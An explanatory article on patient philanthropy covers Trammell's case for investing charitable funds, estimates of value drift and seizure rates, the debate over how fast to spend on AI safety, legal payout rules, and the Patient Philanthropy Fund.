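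Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to quantify the case for spending soon. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. They modelled the money, research and influence of people working to reduce AI risk, and looked for the spending schedule most likely to lead to a good outcome. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%. In most cases the best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

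Trammell found errors in the model and advised anyone using it to check the details carefully. For example, the value of spending after a "fire alarm", an event that convinces funders AGI is close, depended on the units used for money. Cook replied that this error should not affect the main results, which were calculated assuming no spending after the alarm. But that assumption probably makes the recommended early spending too high if good opportunities remain after the alarm.

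Michael Dickens's earlier model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gave a best rate of no more than 5% a year, even when AGI was close. He warned readers that the model was wrong, though perhaps still useful. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) later took a simpler approach to his own charitable savings. He assumed that money would stop mattering once AI transformed the world, and wanted to give an equal amount every year until then. If he knew the date was ten years away, he could give a tenth of the fund each year, ignoring returns, but he does not know the date.

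Cook said in *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* that AI timelines were his main reason for favouring faster spending. If he thought AGI would probably not arrive this century, he would almost certainly want the movement to spend less now.

### Trammell on saving after automation

Trammell has since developed the other half of his answer, the chance that AI makes saving more rewarding. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered a world in which machines can do all the work. At present, extra machines become less useful when there are too few workers to run them, so returns fall and wages rise as capital accumulates. Once machines can replace the workers, returns would no longer fall for this reason. People who start rich and save most would own a growing share of everything, and so would charitable trusts that commit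 to spending slowly. American foundations must generally pay out 5% of their assets a year, but this would barely slow their growth if interest rates were many times higher.

In the essay, Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a significant share of that future, for heirs or for charity, to start accumulating capital as early as possible. This differs from advising donors to wait. They were asking who would own the wealth, and made no claim about when such AI will arrive. A trust could hold a large part of the world's capital and still have missed the chance to prevent a disaster.

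In June 2026 Trammell, by then head of economics at the research group Epoch, told Patel that he expected machines to take over the entire supply chain for at least some goods. His central prediction was that people would keep finding new machine-made things to buy and spend only a small share of their income on services that need a human. Most income would then go to owners of capital, though he said it could go either way. Trammell wrote on the Forum that the question of when donors should give remained "important and non-obvious".

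### New money from AI companies

By late 2025, donors had a more immediate reason to hurry. Many employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, knew about effective altruism and intended to give away part of their shares. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) argued that a dollar donated by the movement would probably do much more good in the next few months than after these employees began giving. Its author planned to donate more that year but acknowledged that Anthropic might fail or its staff might prefer other causes.

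*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimated that donations to AI safety charities would be about $1.6 billion in 2026, and that the total that will ever be available is over $100 billion in today's terms. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff could together give around $50 billion a year to all causes. If AI safety funding rose tenfold and returns were logarithmic, each additional dollar would do a tenth as much good, so a donor who waited would need their investments to grow tenfold to do as much good as by giving now.

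New donors may also arrive too late. *We need unhobbled donors* pointed out that researchers need training and organisations need years to earn trust, so existing donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late. Other Forum users worried that charities would avoid criticising AI companies once their donors' fortunes depended on those companies.

One Forum commenter thought events had instead vindicated Trammell. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a major donor to the movement, collapsed in 2022. If people had listened to Trammell, the commenter wrote, they might have put much of the FTX money aside. Another user objected that donors expect charities to spend their gifts, and would be furious to find a charity quietly investing them. Someone replied that this was true of charities raising money for the current year, but saw nothing wrong with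 people investing their own money. In any case, setting money aside could have preserved only funds that had already left FTX and that its creditors could not reclaim, not gifts that Bankman-Fried had merely promised.

### Waiting for the intelligence explosion

In 2026 MacAskill revived the case for waiting, but for years instead of centuries. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argued that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply their money perhaps 10 to 100 times by investing. They thought donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI improves extremely fast, partly by doing AI research itself, because they could then pay AIs to do research instead of struggling to hire people. Trammell had made a similar point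 about waiting within a pivotal century.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reported that MacAskill's draft suggested large donors might give about 5% of their budgets before the end of 2029, and proposed 30% to 50% instead. Most of the other future donors already own AI shares, so their fortunes will grow as fast as anyone's. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding. If that donor waits until the money grows to $10 billion, the others may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share will be 1%. She also feared that by then humans would have lost much of their influence to the AI systems they were paying.

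The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing that by the time the investments paid off, humanity would either have lost already or be winning with plenty of money available. Carol N answered that this missed part of MacAskill's reasoning. MacAskill believes that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so he cares more about reaching the best of them than about preventing extinction. A donor who agrees may find better opportunities once the explosion has begun.

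Some work cannot wait. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, noted that researchers need time to grow crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and to build pilot factories. He wanted this finished long before AGI, because he expected the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI approached. MacAskill and Davidson thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worried that the case might fail altogether if giving away large sums well depends on years of trial and error that AI labour cannot shorten.

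## Whether a fund can last, and how much to spend each year

A donor who waits a century needs a fund that survives that long and managers who still share her aims. Trammell tried to estimate the chances of this from the record of older institutions, but founders often left their aims unclear. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, celebrated its 400th anniversary in 2011, and Wiblin suggested that its wealth had grown out of proportion to the number of poor Scots there. If its founders cared about Scots above all, the charity has followed their wishes for four centuries, but if they only saw poor Scots as the most pressing problem of their own time, it may have failed to serve their aims for much of that period.

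### Institutions that tried to last

Trammell described the other cases to Wiblin and colleagues from memory and got at least one detail wrong. He thought Philadelphia had spent Benjamin Franklin's gift after about a hundred years, while Boston had put its share into municipal bonds that paid very little. Hanson gives figures for both funds up to 1990, so Philadelphia cannot have spent everything by then. Trammell thought Franklin might still have done more good this way than by giving the money away at once, though not astronomically more.

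The Holdeen trust did worse. According to Trammell, a man named Holden changed his name to Holdeen and left money to make his descendants very rich in a thousand years. His children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world, and the judge let them have the money. Trammell said family trusts in general had done badly, and cited the economist Greg Mankiw on how rarely they last.

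Medieval religious orders took vows of poverty but often had palaces two hundred years later. Reformers then founded stricter branches, while the original orders kept the money. A patient donor would count this as a failure, even though the ideals survived.

Trammell thought American foundations had kept to their missions. The Rockefeller Foundation dates only from 1913, though he described it and others as a few hundred years old. Waqfs, the charitable trusts of Islamic law, have a much longer history. Their managers had to keep to the founder's purpose indefinitely, such as funding education across the Ottoman Empire or running a soup kitchen in Palestine. Trammell recalled that waqfs came to own more than a tenth, and in places more than a fifth, of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire before they were lost to seizure or the First World War.

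### The estimate of 0.5% a year

Trammell estimated the combined rate of value drift and seizure at half a percent a year. He based this on what he called a cursory look at institutions of the past thousand years that were intended to last and had fairly well-defined values. At that rate, a fund would serve its purpose for 200 years on average.

Trammell had not written the work up, and the figure is probably too low because people remember the institutions that lasted. Leaving out family trusts lowers it further, though he did so because he thought a clear objective made charities and religions harder to divert.

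The estimate matters because waiting is no longer worthwhile once the rate exceeds people's impatience. The table assumes the 2% impatience from the earlier example and ignores other risks.

| Yearly rate of drift and seizure | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 300 years | Yearly gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 74% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 22% | 1.5% |
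| 2% | 50 years | 13% | 0.2% | None |
| 4.5% | 22 years | 1% | One in a million | A loss of 2.5% |

Trammell's 279-year example left out this risk. With η at 1.2, adding a 0.5% annual risk lengthens the wait from about 290 years to about 390, and the fund has roughly a one-in-seven chance of lasting that long.

*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, a Forum post, argues that direct estimates of these risks can only be speculative. It proposes starting from the rate at which ordinary investors discount the future, which market returns reveal, and adjusting for how philanthropists differ. But the main difference is impatience, which is also hard to measure.

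### The dispute over failed charities

The 4.5% in the table comes from a much more pessimistic estimate, that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, which works out at about 4.5% a year. Gwern, an essayist who writes on the discussion site LessWrong, cited it when he attacked the idea of a trust lasting 12,000 years. He added that he knew of no survivors among the countless endowed temples and hospitals of the Greco-Roman world, and that very few of the many thousands of waqfs were left.

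Trammell replied in his working paper that some founders may not have meant their institutions to be permanent, and that the failures were not independent. Suppose each year there is a 0.5% chance of a conquest that wipes out every waqf in a region. A waqf then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founder had split it into a billion tiny waqfs, the same conquest would have destroyed them all, and someone counting a billion failures might conclude that the odds of survival were below one in a billion.

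Gwern answered that founders plainly meant temples and monasteries to last forever, and that Islamic law gave waqfs no other option. He said that if they all failed, that is a valid observation about their durability. Trammell said he meant only that even a fairly low yearly risk of failure could leave no survivors.

He is right about the statistics. With a 0.5% chance of failing each year, an institution has about one chance in 14,000 of lasting 1,900 years, so the absence of Roman survivors is only weak evidence against his figure. But Gwern's examples also come from India, China, Japan, England and the Islamic world, so they cover many separate disasters. They are strong evidence against a plan to wait a thousand years, but much weaker evidence against a plan to wait one hundred.

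Another commenter thought the risk of seizure had fallen strikingly in advanced societies. Gwern doubted it, and pointed to the danger of nuclear war. He also gave the example of Wellington R. Burt's estate, which lost most of its value without any seizure. Its trustees turned about $400 million, adjusted for inflation, into about $100 million over almost a century of American growth.

### Funds that are too faithful, too rich or too powerful

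A fund can also stick too closely to its founder's wishes. Wiblin mentioned the Rhodes scholarships, which were at first open only to white men. He believed that changing this required an act of Parliament. He had also heard a story, possibly apocryphal, about a charity for the war widows of one English village. When few widows remained, the charity asked a court to let it help all the village's poor, but the court told it to look harder for widows.

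Trammell thought that how tightly a founder should bind her fund's managers depended on how sure she was of her values. A founder certain of a simple moral theory could write it into the charter and make it easy to sue managers who strayed from it. A less certain founder should leave room for later reflection, at the risk that the money goes to whatever the managers come to value. He relayed MacAskill's idea of a committee that replaces one member at a time. Wiblin hoped that managers who belonged to a living intellectual community would change their minds at about the right speed.

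Growth can itself endanger a fund. Wiblin expected a huge endowment to attract people who wanted to take it over, and Lempel doubted that past cases showed how society would react to a fund that owned a noticeable part of the economy. Gwern pointed out that the Catholic Church owned something like a quarter of England before it lost its property there, and that the warlord Oda Nobunaga made war on Japanese Buddhist monasteries that had become political and military powers.

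Trammell accepted that a larger fund might be more likely to be seized, but he was unsure. A rich fund can pay for better legal protection, and many small fortunes had disappeared along with the waqfs. He preferred many separate trusts, whose owners would agree roughly on how fast to spend, to one fund with a rich person's name on it. Separate trusts would be less conspicuous, but a government could still tax or seize all of them with a single law.

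Bouchard went further in comments under his post. He thought governments were practically certain to outlaw patient foundations that tried to accumulate as much as simple extrapolation implies. If they didn't, he thought the foundations were equally certain to contribute to plutocracy or authoritarianism. Trammell replied that his paper discussed such possibilities at length, and that they might outweigh the argument from impatience but probably did not. The danger depends on scale, and as calculated earlier, even a $10 billion fund would own well under 1% of the world's wealth after two centuries. A single fund would therefore take far longer than that to become a political threat.

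### Whether the law allows it

Bouchard also said that the philosopher David Thorstad had claimed patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. American law restricts it but doesn't ban it. A private foundation must generally pay out 5% of its assets each year. At that rate, a foundation that earns 5.2% a year stays about the same size, and one that earns 7% grows by less than 2% a year.

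Many charitable funds are exempt even from this. *Pay It Forward?* (Galle 2016) explains that US tax law treats an organisation as a private foundation if its money comes from just a few sources. The rules exempt public charities, which have broader support. A donor-advised fund is an account at such a charity. The donor claims the full tax deduction when paying in and later advises the charity on where to send the money.

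In some ways the law encourages delay. The tax deduction is the same whether a charity spends the money this year or in several centuries, and more than a dozen states presume that managers have failed in their duty if they spend over about 7% of their assets in a year. Galle objects to all this and wants larger compulsory payouts and tighter rules for donor-advised funds, because he thinks waiting moves money from a time when it is scarce to one when foundations will have plenty.

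Trammell said that charitable trusts in the United States and Britain could avoid the 5% rule. This is doubtful for the United States because, according to Galle, the tax category depends on where the money comes from, and a trust with one rich founder has a single source. Trammell recalled that a proposal to introduce a 5% requirement in Britain had failed. Thorstad's claim, as Bouchard reports it, is therefore wrong about the United States and apparently about Britain. But laws can change within a fund's lifetime. In June 2021, Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill to impose payout requirements on donor-advised funds.

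### Why uncertainty can favour waiting

Trammell argued that uncertainty about investment returns over the next century strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose returns are equally likely to be 0% or 10% a year for the whole century. A dollar then becomes either $1 or about $13,800, for an average of about $6,900. If the return were known to be 5% a year, the dollar would become only about $130. The average is so much higher in the first case because the same rate lasts all century. If a coin toss chose between 0% and 10% every year, the average would also be about $130.

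The same reasoning applies to drift and seizure. A fund known to face a 0.5% risk each year has a 37% chance of lasting 200 years. If the risk is instead equally likely to be zero every year or 1% every year, the chance rises to 57%.

Lempel objected that the fund would be enormous in the cases that produce these high averages, so each extra dollar would do less good. If the good done grows with the logarithm of the fund's size, this effect removes the whole advantage. An even chance of multiplying the fund by 1 or by 13,800 is then worth the same as multiplying it by about 117 for certain, slightly less than the 130 from a steady 5% return.

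Trammell replied that nobody knows how sharply returns diminish either, and that most of the value lies in the cases where they diminish slowly. Lempel himself added that the objection matters only if the fund supplies much of the money for its cause. Newcomers might also give the cause so much money that the fund becomes worthless, but Trammell calculated that even a two-in-three chance of this would only cut the fund's expected value to a third.

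### How much to spend each year

As a rule of thumb, Trammell said that all the patient donors to a cause should together spend a share of their assets each year equal to the philanthropic discount rate, δ, and invest the rest. This applies if impact is logarithmic in yearly spending and the present is a typical time.

To see why, let c be the amount that donors spend in a year. With logarithmic impact, an extra dollar does good in proportion to 1/c. If donors invest that dollar at a return of r for t years, it becomes e^(rt) dollars, with a chance of e^(−δt) of still serving its purpose. On the best schedule, a dollar does the same expected good whether donors spend it now or later:

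1/c₀ = e^((r − δ)t) / cₜ, so cₜ = c₀ × e^((r − δ)t)

Spending therefore grows by r − δ a year. To pay for spending t years from now, donors must set aside cₜ × e^(−rt) today, which equals c₀ × e^(−δt). Added up over all future years, this comes to c₀/δ. It must equal their total assets, W, and so

c₀ = δW

The return doesn't affect how much to spend each year because its two opposite effects cancel out. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also makes later donors richer, so each of their dollars does less good.

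*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a more general formula for the share, (rη − r + δ)/η, where η measures how fast the returns to spending diminish. With a return r of 5% and a δ of 1%, donors should spend 1% a year if η is 1, but 3% if η is 2.

Assets here include the present value of future donations. Trammell counted effective altruists' assets as about $10 billion at Open Philanthropy, a few billion from other rich donors, and ordinary members' pledges. By a very rough calculation, the movement was spending about 5% of the total each year. The rule would justify this rate if δ were 5%, which he thought quite high.

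Trammell found the arguments that the present is important somewhat persuasive, so he called Open Philanthropy's spending rate only a little too high. Under the rule, a year in which spending matters twice as much as usual should get about twice the usual share. With δ at 1%, the present would have to matter about five times as much as a typical year to justify spending 5%. Trammell also suspected that the rate was close to right by accident, since he understood that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend faster and was still hiring the staff to do so.

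Wiblin worried that a movement run on this logic would recruit and save for ever, like a Ponzi scheme. Trammell answered, as he did on the Forum, that a fund begins spending once it is large relative to its cause. He estimated that this would take fifty years for a narrow cause and a thousand years for raising the world's consumption. If 0.5% of funds were lost each year, 78% would last fifty years and fewer than 1% would last a thousand.

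The rule that donors should spend something every year applies to the combined spending of everyone who funds the cause, so it is compatible with long delays like these by a single donor. If impatient donors already spend more than the right share, a patient donor brings the total closer to it by spending nothing.

Wiblin was still uneasy, because groups that devote themselves to self-promotion have usually turned out to be scams. Lempel thought the movement needed to do some visible good early to show that it was sincere. Trammell worried less about appearances, since anyone could read the reasoning, but he agreed that some money should go now to cheap ways to help and learn.

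### When other donors respond

One donor's saving may change very little. Trammell thought Open Philanthropy would probably offset most of what listeners did, spending on average about one extra dollar for every dollar they saved.

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, analyses spending decisions as a game between funders of the same cause. In the simplest settings, patient funders spend nothing early on and less patient ones spend nothing later. The less patient have what he calls a "first-mover advantage" because they can spend their own money quickly, knowing that the patient will pay for the later years.

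The patient funder still does better by waiting, especially if his share of the total budget is small. A small donor who spends now adds a little to a cause that already has plenty of money. If he waits until the others have spent theirs, he may provide most of the remaining funding. This assumes that each funder starts with a fixed budget. If new impatient donors keep arriving, as they may now be doing from AI companies, the cause may never run short of money.

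### Trammell's advice to donors

Many effective altruists give a fixed percentage of their income every year. Trammell thought this was almost certainly wrong for anyone whose timing makes a difference. In his view, a donor who thinks the funders of her cause are spending too slowly should give as much as she can now and save for retirement later. If she thinks they are spending too fast, she should save everything she plans to give.

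Trammell suggested a donor-advised fund for savers who fear becoming more selfish, because they cannot take the money back and it grows tax-free. He had opened one in high school after inheriting some money, and his research had not changed his plans. He pointed out that people who save can still spend the money later, whereas spending is irreversible, although missing a chance to prevent a catastrophe is irreversible too.

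Trammell also counts movement building as investment if the recruits learn to be patient too. He doubted that mass outreach could teach patience, and preferred the long conversations that Natalie Cargill of Effective Giving was having with large donors about timing and other questions. He also thought earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate, deserved more attention. The movement then had more money than people to use it, but he expected that imbalance to pass.

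The argument applies less strongly to careers, but Trammell still thought that young people might spend a few more years building skills, including specialist skills that could matter at a pivotal moment. He recommended theory to economists interested in the distant future, because empirical findings go out of date sooner.

Wiblin asked Trammell how likely he was to decide within five years that he should have recommended less saving. Trammell said "maybe a one in three chance".

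### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Lempel said in the interview that donors had no easy way to commit money to long-term investment. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* has offered one since 2021. Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that encourages entrepreneurs to promise part of their profits to charity, and Trammell's research inspired its work on the timing of giving. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the Fund began as a special trust within the organisation's British arm, with $1 million from early supporters.

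Founders Pledge pays the Fund's running costs and lists $3,249,320 as currently invested. The money initially went into a low-fee global share index fund. Trammell and Eva Vivalt sit on the Fund's five-person management committee, which can wait years, decades or centuries for an exceptional opportunity. Until then, the committee keeps in practice by making one grant a year worth less than 1% of the Fund.

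The latest grant listed, from September 2025, is $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. This is about 0.17% of the current balance, a third of what the spending rule would give with δ at 0.5%. The 2024 grant of $2,600 was for British policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology.

The Fund is due to become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million, whichever comes first. Reaching that amount would take nearly seventy years at a 5.2% return with no new donations.
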